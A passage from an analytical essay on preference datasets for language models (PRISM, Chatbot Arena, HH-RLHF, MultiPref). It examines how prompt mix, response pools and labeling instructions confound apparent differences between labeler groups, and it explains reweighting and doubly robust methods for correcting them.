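The same problem arises with individuals. *Inverse Constitutional AI* extracts a three-principle constitution for each of two anonymous Chatbot Arena users, selected because their preferences seemed to differ. One user had given 12 labels and the other 9, and again there was no test set.

For the user with 12 labels, agreement was 93% when the judge used that user's own principles and 83% when it used the other user's. For the user with 9 labels, it was 94% and 80%. These gaps amount to only 1.2 and 1.3 labels. Without any principles, the judge already matched 10 of the first user's 12 labels and 8 of the second user's 9, so a personal constitution could add at most two matches for the first user and one for the second.

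The principles again reflect the prompts. The first user's constitutions favor a clear explanation of a joke's wordplay and an accurate timeline of the Beatles, while the second user's favor stories that don't end abruptly. Most people would want all of these things, so the same person could hold both sets of preferences. The researchers had encouraged such rules by instructing the model to propose principles tied to the topic of each pair, and they used the same setup for PRISM. They conclude that the constitutions capture individual differences, but add that results will vary with the pair of users. The study can't show that the differences come from the users' tastes, because the gap is only about one label and the users have no prompts in common.

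### How far the researchers' own claims go

*Inverse Constitutional AI* is more careful about the regional groups. Kirk and colleagues had reported the ranking shifts without a concrete explanation, and the paper describes its principles as "possible explanations". It says that a principle can fit the labels without having guided the labelers, and that quite different constitutions can fit equally well. It also warns that malicious actors could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group's labels suits a prejudice. The software displays a warning against misinterpretation whenever it produces a constitution.

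These cautions mostly concern inferring people's reasoning from their labels, since people may have chosen concise responses without having conciseness in mind. But because the 30 pairs were selected on the outcome, they can't even show that Group A chose concise responses more often than anyone else did. The distinction matters for later users because the public description of the *Inverse Constitutional AI* software lists understanding differences between user groups among its purposes.

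The study also doesn't settle its narrower question of why Group A favored Mistral-7b. A trait common in a model's wins helps explain them only if it is less common in its losses. If Mistral-7b was just as concise when it lost, conciseness doesn't explain why it won.

### The missing controls

PRISM contains the data for better comparisons. The simplest would use all the pairs that each group judged, including Mistral-7b's losses and Llama-2-7b's wins. In the invented example, this alone removes the false difference, because the longer response wins 60 of 100 contests in both groups.

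Another control would apply the same selection to people outside the group, scoring Group A's principles on the pairs in which outsiders preferred Mistral-7b. PRISM has at least 107 comparisons for every two models, so it has at least 2,140 between Mistral-7b and the 20 other models, most of them judged by people from other regions. If agreement were again about 77%, the principles would describe Mistral-7b's wins in general. A much lower figure would be the first sign of something particular to Group A, though it could also arise because outsiders asked different questions.

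Shuffling the group labels would measure how large a gap the procedure produces when the groups have no regional difference. The researchers would assign participants to two groups at random, keep the first group's choices of Mistral-7b and the second group's rejections of Llama-2-7b, and rerun all five steps, repeating this many times. Neither random group would share a regional taste, so any failure to transfer would come from the selection, the fitting or chance. The real gap would be evidence of a difference between the regional groups only if it were larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps. The test would be affordable, since the researchers put the cost of a run of similar size on another dataset at about $2.20.

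Held-out data would show whether the principles fit labels that the algorithm hasn't seen. The researchers ran this test on AlpacaEval, a larger dataset whose labels they reversed. Principles extracted from 65 pairs matched 66% of the labels on 65 new ones, compared with 27% for a judge without principles. Group A is too small for a precise test, because holding out half of its 30 pairs would leave 15 to test on, each worth almost seven percentage points. Held-out data also can't correct for selection on the outcome. If the test pairs are more of Mistral-7b's wins, a rule that merely recognizes Mistral-7b's style will pass.

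## Seven feedback datasets that seem to hold opposite preferences

PRISM's regional groups at least used the same interface, read the same instructions and saw responses from the same set of models. Labelers in separate datasets usually share none of these, so a difference in preferences between datasets could come from the prompts, the responses or the task as easily as from the labelers.

Movva and colleagues compared seven datasets, five of them in detail: PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena), and Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit comments with their vote counts. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. The paper's abstract presents the main contrast as a difference between people, in which Reddit users prefer informality and jokes while annotators in HH-RLHF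 and PRISM disprefer them. The paper itself concludes more cautiously that preferences depend on "dataset context", which its evidence supports better.

### From pairs of responses to win-rate changes

The method first finds how paired responses differ. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model reads 300 more pairs and picks the response in each that fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these choices correlate with the feature's values.

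The features that pass this check are the dataset's measurable preferences. They depend only on the responses, so a researcher can list them before anyone labels a pair.

Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response labelers chose. The researchers estimate each one with a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly response A shows the feature than response B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A positive β means that, between responses of equal length, the one that shows the feature more strongly tends to be preferred.

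Because β is hard to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report a win-rate change. This is response A's predicted win rate when A shows the feature more, minus its predicted win rate when response B does, controlling for length. They randomized the order of the responses, so a change of −30 points means the response that shows the feature more wins about 35% of such pairs and the other wins about 65%.

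The regression controls only for length. It leaves out the prompt, so β averages over whatever people happened to ask. The researchers tested whether information about the prompt would improve their predictions, and on average it barely helped. But that test covers variation among prompts within a dataset, and prompts can differ much more between datasets. Even within HH-RLHF, letting the effect of a response depend on its prompt raised the prediction score from 0.647 to 0.674, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

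Since each dataset has its own autoencoder, features from different datasets rarely match exactly. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose 12 general descriptions and had GPT-5-mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some preferences recurred across datasets, notably for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting, but others reversed from one dataset to another.

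### Jokes and slang

On Reddit, informal language or slang raised a comment's win rate by 7 points, and answering with a joke instead of detailed guidance raised it by 3. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language raised the win rate by 9 points. In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity raised it by 14. These preferences differ, but they are slight. An informal comment on Reddit wins about 54% of comparable pairs, and a formal response in PRISM wins about 55%.

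After correcting for the number of features tested, the researchers found significant effects for 12 of Reddit's 25 features, 13 of PRISM's 23, and 15 of HH-RLHF's 24. The effects of informal language and tone are probably significant, judging by their size and how common each feature is. The 3-point effect of jokes probably isn't, because 15 of Reddit's features had larger effects and only 12 were significant.

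The 12 general descriptions gave a similar picture. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's largest effect was against one. But the datasets differ in much more than their labelers:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts, and why | Who or what wrote the responses | What the label records |
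|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Forum users, for their own purposes | Other forum users | Upvotes from many readers |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, for their own purposes | Two language models | The visitor's own vote |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators, for a labeling task | Language models | A judgment of helpfulness or of harmlessness |
| PRISM | Paid participants, often asked for a topic tied to their values or a controversy | 21 language models, told to be brief | The participant's own rating |
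| Community Alignment | Annotators asked to discuss their values | One language model told to give diverse answers | The annotator's choice among four responses |

Any of these differences could make jokes more popular on Reddit. People post jokes there when they think they have a good one, while a flippant reply in HH-RLHF comes from an early language model and may just be a failure to take the question seriously. Reddit readers also lose nothing when a joke replaces an answer, because somebody else asked the question. And a PRISM participant who has just raised abortion or a war has an obvious reason to want a sober answer, even if they enjoy jokes on a forum.

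The researchers also selected pairs differently across datasets. They kept Reddit pairs only if the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. For PRISM, they compared the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one and treated the rest as ties. Dropping close pairs tends to exaggerate an effect without reversing it, so the direction of a win-rate change is more comparable across datasets than its size.

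Jokes and informality do well on Chatbot Arena, as they do on Reddit, even though Chatbot Arena's responses come from language models and each label is one user's vote. Reddit's human authorship and crowd voting therefore can't be the whole explanation. Movva and colleagues note a consistent split, with Reddit and Chatbot Arena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. The same split separates people who came with their own questions from people whom researchers recruited for a task. But recruitment changes who labels, what they ask and why they answer, and five datasets are too few to separate these influences.

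The preference for jokes on Chatbot Arena may come from the kinds of prompts included rather than from the labelers. *VibeCheck* found that humor was associated with winning on Chatbot Arena's writing prompts and with losing on its technical ones. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, because correctness might dominate those choices. This was sensible for their purposes, but it probably made jokes look more popular than they would across all of Chatbot Arena's prompts.

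### Refusals

The contrast over refusals is larger. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect among the 22 features tested and one of seven that were significant. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by 14 points, which tied for the largest effect in that dataset and so was very probably significant. A refusal therefore wins about 35% of the relevant pairs on Chatbot Arena and about 57% in HH-RLHF.

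However, the two features cover different requests. The examples that Movva and colleagues print from Chatbot Arena mostly ask for erotic or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The same person could want a chatbot to write a lurid story but refuse to give advice on hurting someone. None of the 12 general descriptions isolates refusal, so the evidence for the contrast comes from these two features.

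Labels within HH-RLHF also depend on what the user asked. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, as much as complying with a violent or illegal request did. How often evasive responses lose in a dataset will therefore depend heavily on how many of its prompts are harmful.

The instructions differ as well. Annotators judged part of HH-RLHF for harmlessness, and under that instruction refusing a dangerous request is the correct choice, whatever the annotator would want as a user. Visitors to Chatbot Arena have no such instruction and have usually asked for what the model refuses to provide. People who think a chatbot should decline to write erotica seldom ask for it, so few of them vote on responses to such requests. The votes therefore reflect the preferences of people who make these requests more than those of the site's visitors in general.

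Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions also lowered a response's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 14 points, and Movva and colleagues checked whether a dislike of refusals could explain this. The effect remained when they controlled for refusal and when they removed the 8.8% of pairs that contained an explicit refusal. Voters evidently wanted the content itself and weren't just reacting to refusals.

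A difference between volunteers and recruited labelers can't explain the whole contrast. PRISM's participants were recruited and paid £9 an hour, but they too disliked refusals. Giving an informative answer of several sentences, rather than a refusal or a brief acknowledgment, raised the win rate in PRISM by 44 points, and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, which resembles HH-RLHF in this respect. So refusals did well in datasets with a safety task and badly in those without one. The simplest explanation is that the requests and instructions differed, though the labelers may differ too.

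The source of the conflict matters to developers who train a model on several datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or have unexpected effects. If the conflict comes from the prompts, a reward model can in principle resolve it, because its input includes the prompt and it can learn that refusals suit some requests and not others. If the conflict comes from the labelers or their instructions, the model can't determine from the prompt alone which preference to follow.

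### One instruction and two response pools

PRISM and Community Alignment come closer to a controlled comparison, because they shared an instruction for values-guided conversations but got their responses from different sources. PRISM used 21 models, while Community Alignment used one model told to give diverse answers.

The preferences that can be measured in PRISM and Community Alignment barely overlap. Many of PRISM's 23 features concern whether and how a model engages with the question. In 23% of pairs, the responses differed in whether they gave an informative answer, and in 20% they differed in willingness to express an opinion. Other PRISM features concern stock phrases such as "As an AI". Community Alignment's 31 features include sustainability, luxury, community ties, technological solutions and out-of-the-way travel tips, and none is about refusing.

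Community Alignment alone gives no sign that people mind refusals, and PRISM alone gives no sign that they mind unsolicited advice about sustainability. Neither absence is evidence about the labelers. In one example that Movva and colleagues print, a user requests stylish formal outfits, and the losing response opens by urging that sustainability come first in fashion. Few models would volunteer this, but this one had a reason to, because it had been told to represent diverse values.

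This comparison is less tightly controlled than it appears, because only 31% of PRISM's conversations were values-guided, and the researchers don't list separating the conversation types among their preprocessing steps. Some of PRISM's features, such as whether a response addresses abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, clearly depend on the prompts. Repeating the analysis on only the values-guided conversations would be a better test. Even so, features like the sustainability one most likely come from how Community Alignment generated its responses.

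The response pool can also reverse an apparent preference. In an invented example, everybody has the same tastes and asks the same question. They choose a practical answer over one about sustainability 80% of the time, and an answer about sustainability over a refusal 90% of the time. Two datasets pair the sustainability answer with different rivals:

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is a practical answer | 90% of pairs | 10% of pairs |
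| Rival is a refusal | 10% of pairs | 90% of pairs |
| Sustainability answer wins | 27% | 83% |

The labels in X suggest that people dislike talk of sustainability, and the labels in Y suggest that they like it. Matching the prompts or controlling for length would not remove the contradiction, because the prompts are already identical and the responses could all be the same length.

### PRISM against Chatbot Arena

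Labels from PRISM and Chatbot Arena also produce different rankings of the models. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena data and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as zephyr-7b did significantly better. They suggest that the prompts may explain some of the difference, since Chatbot Arena has more coding and other practical tasks and PRISM has more controversial and cultural prompts. The participants may also matter, because PRISM's are more diverse and had different incentives from people using a website for their own purposes. They add that response length, formatting and refusals may have affected the rankings.

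Length is a likely factor because PRISM limited responses to 50 words. Kirk and colleagues set the limit to keep length from influencing the ratings and to avoid tiring participants, but it can also change which model looks best. A model that excels at long, well-organized explanations has little chance to show this in 50 words, while a smaller model can write a good short paragraph. Longer responses scored higher, so models that exceeded the limit may also have gained an advantage over those that kept to it. This is conjecture, because Kirk and colleagues didn't also run the study without the limit.

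Even rare refusals could affect model rankings. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly showed a refusal losing to an unsafe response, reversed their labels and ranked the models again. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of contests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two groups that differ in how often they make requests that models refuse could therefore produce quite different rankings.

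The datasets also differ in the tone their labels favor. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared a trait annotator's answers with people's choices. They scored each trait's strength from −1 to 1, combining how often the trait distinguishes the responses with how well it predicts the choice. Politeness scored 0.15 in PRISM and 0.01 in a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. Casual language scored −0.05 in PRISM and 0.02 in the Chatbot Arena sample.

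Strength mixes measurable with expressed preferences, so the table separates the two. It uses the two components that Findeis and colleagues also report, with their agreement scores converted into win rates.

| Trait | Pairs in which it differs: PRISM | Pairs in which it differs: Chatbot Arena | Response with more of it wins: PRISM | Response with more of it wins: Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
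| Politeness | 58% | 42% | 63% | 51% |
| Casual language | 17% | 12% | 35% | 60% |
| Structured formatting | 20% | 71% | 73% | 62% |
| Bold and italics | 2% | 60% | 68% | 57% |

When one response was better structured than the other, PRISM's participants chose it more often than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Structured formatting still had a lower strength score in PRISM (0.09) than on Chatbot Arena (0.17), because PRISM's responses seldom differed in formatting rather than because of a weaker preference. Such differences were probably rare in part because a 50-word answer has little room for headings and lists.

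For politeness and casual language, though, the gap remains even among pairs in which the trait varied. The casual response won 35% of such pairs in PRISM and 60% in Chatbot Arena, so how often the trait varied can't explain the contrast. The prompts still could, as could whatever else distinguished the casual responses. Findeis and colleagues caution that the same annotators may encourage different traits in different contexts. A casual answer is easier to like when the question is about a television show than when it is about a war.

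The trait measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because politeness and casualness are hard for language models to judge consistently. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate traits in both datasets. When they compared newer models' responses with those of GPT-4o, they repeated the annotation with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two annotators sometimes disagreed sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness with one annotator and −0.22 with the other, and GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 and 0.63 for casualness. Using one annotator for both feedback datasets makes the comparison fairer, but that annotator may still apply "polite" differently to a debate about religion and to a request for code. A second annotator could check the measurements. Reweighting the prompts could show how much of the gap comes from topic, if the two datasets share enough topics.

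## Reweighting votes to a common mix of prompts

Where two groups' prompts overlap, reweighting can match their prompt mixes by counting some labels more than others. It needs no new labels, so it is attractive for data from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Votes in different languages, on different topics or from different periods come from different mixes of prompts. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the shares of hard, coding and math prompts rose after the site opened in April 2023, and hard prompts were more common during the school year. Changes to the site can also alter the mix. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into two-model contests. These chats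 tend to have longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. If votes from late 2026 favored detailed answers more than votes from 2025 did, the new prompts could be the reason.

### What Arena's categories and controls adjust for

Arena ranks AI models with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each one and predicts the winner of a contest from the difference between the two scores. For a category leaderboard, Arena repeats the calculation using only votes on prompts in that category. A language detector and simple rules sort some of the prompts. For vaguer categories, a language model checks each prompt against a list of criteria. Arena tested its creative writing classifier against labels from another language model. The classifier found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it put in the category didn't belong there.

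In November 2025, Arena added eight occupational categories and an Expert category, which covers 5.5% of prompts. The category names sound like they describe people, but they describe prompts. Arena selects Expert prompts for their specificity and depth of reasoning, although its help page describes them as "created by expert contributors" (Arena, 2026). The Expert ranking therefore excludes a surgeon's vote on a birthday poem but may include a student's vote on a hard exam question.

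Style control deals with the responses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(left model wins) = σ(score of left model − score of right model + γ · z)

Here z measures how the two responses differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ is how much each difference affects the vote. Length had the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses style control. In a later post on sentiment control, Arena also controlled for the number of emojis and the response's tone, which a language model graded from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

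Neither control includes the prompt, so a difference in prompt mix can change the style coefficient γ. The invented morning and evening groups have the same tastes, but they chose the longer response 64% and 46% of the time because they asked different questions. Suppose the models are otherwise evenly matched, and z is 1 when the left response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Fitting the formula to each group separately gives γ = ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58 for the morning group and γ = ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 for the evening group.

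Arena's results suggest that style's effects depend on the prompt. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". In August 2025, Arena switched off style control by default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

Arena also adjusts for which models appear and how it presents them. Its ranking formula gives less weight to battles between frequently paired models, so that popular models don't dominate the scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) claims that this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how the site pairs models. In the converted chats, voters favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

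| Arena's method | What it holds constant or balances | Confound it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaderboards | The kind of prompt | Prompts, as finely as the categories divide them |
| Style control | Length and formatting | Responses |
| Sentiment control | Tone and emojis | Responses |
| Weights for model frequency | How often each model appears | Response pool |
| Terms for position and company | Side of the screen, and who made the previous model | Interface and earlier conversation |

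Arena designed these methods to compare models. A study of labelers may need to keep the style effects that style control removes, because a taste for long answers is the kind of preference the study is meant to measure. None of the methods adjusts the votes of two groups to the same mix of prompts.

### Splitting a 14.5-point gap

Consider two invented groups of voters, A and B, who differ both in what they ask and in what they like:

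| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice prompts | 70% | 30% |
| Share of look-ups | 30% | 70% |
| Chose the longer response, advice | 70% | 60% |
| Chose the longer response, look-ups | 50% | 45% |
| Chose the longer response, overall | 64% | 49.5% |

The raw gap is 14.5 points. Applying each group's own rates to the same reference mix, which demographers call direct standardization, removes the effect of the prompt mix. With equal numbers of advice prompts and look-ups, group A would choose the longer response 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% of the time, and group B would choose it 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5% of the time. The gap shrinks to 7.5 points, and the other 7.0 points are the composition effect.

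Kitagawa's formula gives the same split, because the two groups' average share of each kind of prompt is 50%. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published a version that uses regression. With it, a researcher can adjust for several measured features at once, such as topic, length and difficulty, instead of sorting prompts into a few kinds.

The split depends on the reference mix:

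| Reference mix | Remaining gap | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's (30% advice) | 6.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Equal (50% advice) | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Group A's (70% advice) | 8.5 points | 6.0 points |

The choice of mix can even reverse the result. If group B had chosen the longer response in 55% of look-ups, the remaining gap would be 5.5 points with A's mix and −0.5 points with B's.

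A researcher should therefore choose the mix to suit the question, preferably before seeing the results. A developer might use the mix of prompts its product receives.

### Weights from a classifier

Real prompts vary in too many ways to balance by hand, as one could with only two kinds of prompt. A researcher can instead estimate, for each prompt x, the probability e(x) that it came from group A. To do this, the researcher pools the prompts and trains a classifier to tell the two groups' prompts apart, without showing it the votes. The researcher splits the data into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no prompt is scored by a classifier that has memorized who wrote it.

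Each of A's votes then gets a weight of 1/e(x), and each of B's votes gets 1/(1 − e(x)). A prompt typical of group B is rare in group A, so A's few votes on such prompts count for more. These weights bring both groups to the prompt mix of the pooled data. Leaving A's votes unweighted and giving each of B's votes a weight of e(x)/(1 − e(x)) brings B to A's mix instead.

Suppose groups A and B cast 1,000 votes each. A vote on an advice prompt has a 70% chance of coming from A, and a vote on a look-up has a 30% chance. A's 700 votes on advice get a weight of 1.43 each and its 300 votes on look-ups get 3.33, so that both kinds have a total weight of 1,000. B's 300 votes on advice get 3.33 and its 700 votes on look-ups get 1.43. The weighted rates are 60% and 52.5%, as before.

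The next step is to check that the two weighted groups have similar shares of each topic, similar prompt lengths, and similar values on features the classifier didn't use. A second classifier, trained on the weighted prompts, should do little better than guessing which group a prompt came from. High accuracy from the first classifier is a bad sign, because it means few of the prompts could have come from either group.

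Weighting also makes the estimates less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For each group in the example, this is 2,000² / 4,762 = 840, so weighting loses as much precision as dropping 160 votes would. The standard error of the 7.5-point gap is about 2.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 12 points. If the same people voted many times, the true uncertainty is larger. Arena had a similar loss of precision in July 2025, when its improved weights for model frequency widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

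The loss of precision grows quickly as the groups' prompts diverge. Reweighting B to A's mix leaves B with an effective sample of 568. If only 5% of B's votes had been on advice, 50 votes would have to count as 700, and B's effective sample would fall to 101. Capping the largest weights recovers some precision but leaves the mixes partly unmatched.

Weighting gives the wrong answer if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Another approach is to model the choices themselves, by estimating the probability mA(x) that a member of A picks the longer response to prompt x and averaging it over the reference mix, but this fails if the model of choices is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two, and *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), a paper on clinical trials, explains that only one of them has to be right. With y equal to 1 when the voter chose the longer response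 and 0 otherwise, the estimate for group A is:

average of mA(x) over the reference prompts + weighted average of [y − mA(x)] over A's votes

Suppose the model of choices predicts 64% for every kind of prompt. At an equal mix, this is 4 points too high. A's actual rates are 6 points above the prediction on advice and 14 points below it on look-ups. Adding the weighted average of these errors, −4 points, corrects the estimate to 60%. If the model of choices is right instead, its errors average zero for each kind of prompt, so faulty weights don't bias the estimate. The researcher repeats the calculation for group B and subtracts one estimate from the other.

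### Uses on preference data in 2025 and 2026

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reweighted two labeler groups' votes to a common prompt mix and reported how much of the gap in their preferences remained. Researchers have compared groups without reweighting and have used similar weights for other purposes.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and weighted the participants. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two models at once, and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

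Petrova and colleagues adjusted their overall ranking to match census data, and their statistical model separates the effect of age from those of ethnicity and politics. Neither step makes younger people's prompts resemble older people's, so some of the difference between age groups may come from their different mixes of prompts. They also had a language model describe the task in each conversation, but used these descriptions only to help explain the votes. Because they released the data, someone could use the descriptions to reweight each age group's votes to a common mix of tasks.

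In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages, giving less weight to votes on common pairings of models. Rankings for a single language or language family separated the models far more sharply than a ranking based on all the votes. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last of the 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

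Small groups may have exaggerated this result, since Moondra and colleagues ranked the models for any group with at least 50 votes, which is fewer than one vote per model. Random groups of votes separated the models much less, but that comparison rules out an effect of group size only if the random groups were equally small. Rankings by task alone separated the models hardly more than the overall ranking did, so differences in the mix of tasks probably explain little of the contrast between languages, at least with task categories as broad as Arena's. Earlier evidence on topics is mixed. LMArena's *Arena Explorer* reports that rankings shifted significantly between programming, creative writing and puzzles, whereas Arena had described the differences between its category rankings as fairly small.

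Some studies reweight prompts, but to train or evaluate models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns weights for training data, including 155,577 Arena votes, so that a reward model performs better on a chosen target. One target was Arena's Expert prompts, where 3,000 examples were used to set the weights and 547 to test the result. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a doubly robust estimate to predict how often people would prefer a new model's responses, given labels on an older model's responses. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) calculates weighted averages within demographic groups of annotators to correct for collecting human labels on some texts more often than others.

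*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the method closest to the one needed here. It estimates the average rating that a target population would give to a target set of prompts and responses, using ratings from different people on different material. The weights account for the rater's characteristics, the content, and the chance that a rater skipped the item. The model of ratings also uses an AI judge prompted to answer as a person with given demographics. The method's confidence intervals remained reliable at higher levels of sampling bias than those of existing methods, in tests that added known amounts of bias to data based on PRISM and on DICES, a set of safety ratings. Estimating two groups' averages over the same target prompts and responses would give the comparison that the regional and age studies lack.

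### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting works only when the two groups' prompts overlap. In a comparison of Arabic and English speakers on Arena, a classifier that sees the original text will identify the language from its alphabet, so every probability will be close to 0 or 1 and the weights will be useless. Translating the prompts before training the classifier would let it compare topics. But the voters would still have read responses in different languages, and a model that writes poor Arabic would lose votes from Arabic speakers whatever their tastes.

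Even groups that share a language can have too few votes to match. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later release of Petrova and colleagues' data, restricted to 15 models. The smallest ethnic group in that subset supplied 1,392 votes. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the group supplied an average of about 13 votes per pair. Dividing those among ten topics would leave about one vote per pair on each topic.

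Matching on topic also leaves differences within each topic. Scale Labs, a research group at the data-labeling company Scale AI, found that health and medicine made up 34.5% of the knowledge questions that healthcare professionals asked chatbots. Even if another group's votes were weighted to the same share, the professionals' questions would probably still be harder, because Scale Labs found that experts ask more difficult questions in their own fields. It rated 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about medicine and 50.7% of legal professionals' questions about law as highly difficult. If harder questions call for longer answers, healthcare professionals will seem to have a stronger preference for long answers than other people do, even after weighting by topic.

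Arena's categories have further problems as a basis for weights. LMArena notes that one message can carry several category tags or none, but Kitagawa's formula requires non-overlapping kinds of prompt whose shares add up to 100%. A researcher would have to treat each combination of tags as its own kind. Under the rules Arena originally described for the coding category, code in the responses also counted, so whether a prompt was classed as coding could depend on which models answered it. Arena tightened the category in October 2025 and applied the new rule to old votes, so shares calculated before and after that date aren't comparable.

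Balancing the prompts does not balance the responses that voters compare. A voter in 2024 and a voter in 2026 could ask the same question and choose between entirely different models. Petrova and colleagues gave all 22 demographic groups access to the same 28 models, but they ran a separate tournament for each group and kept choosing the pairings whose outcomes were most uncertain, so different groups may have seen different pairings. The classifier can also include features of the responses, such as which models wrote them and how much they differ in length, but each added feature makes overlap harder to achieve.

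Some relevant features appear in neither the prompt nor the responses. A nurse testing a chatbot and a worried patient may type the same question about a dose, but the nurse may want one number while the patient wants an explanation. Guerdan and colleagues have to assume that ratings follow the same pattern in both populations after accounting for the measured characteristics of raters and content. Li and colleagues warn that unobserved confounders may affect their style estimates, and propose randomized trials.

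A researcher can at least calculate how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose people with a practical need for the answer choose the longer response 30 points more often than people who are just testing the chatbot. The share of people with a practical need would then have to differ by 25 points between groups A and B to produce the whole 7.5-point gap, because 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. A difference that large is plausible between paid annotators and members of the public, but much less so between two random samples of Arena's visitors.

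## MultiPref: experts, non-experts and an AI judge on the same pairs

Reweighting can balance only the measured features of prompts, while a matched design, in which every group judges the same preference pairs, also balances the unmeasured ones. Miranda and colleagues used a matched design for the MultiPref dataset, published in 2025. Two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) labeled each of its roughly 10,000 pairs.

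MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, 5,323 distinct prompts and 227 human annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Experts were annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field. For each pair, the human annotators either chose the response they preferred and rated the preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Diverging Preferences*).

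### What matching removes

When two groups label the same pairs, the composition part of Kitagawa's formula is zero, no matter how finely a researcher divides the prompts. This is true even for features that nobody recorded, such as how hard a medical question is.

MultiPref's experts and non-experts did the same task, but GPT-4-Turbo received the responses as text with a written instruction. Even on the same pairs, a difference between people and the AI judge could therefore reflect the instruction or the answer format. The comparison between experts and non-experts is less confounded.

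MultiPref also matches groups rather than individuals. Each annotator labeled only part of the dataset, so "the experts" are different people on different pairs.

### The strength metric

Findeis and colleagues used MultiPref to compare the traits that each type of labeler favors. As with PRISM and Chatbot Arena, they compared the answers of a trait annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the labelers' choices and calculated each trait's strength:

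strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait annotator picked one response over the other. The other factor, κ, is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 0.5, so κ equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. In MultiPref, the trait annotator found that one response was more verbose in 96% of pairs. A labeler who chose the more verbose response in 69% of those pairs would have a κ of 0.38 and a strength of about 0.37 (0.96 × 0.38). A negative strength means the response with more of the trait tended to lose.

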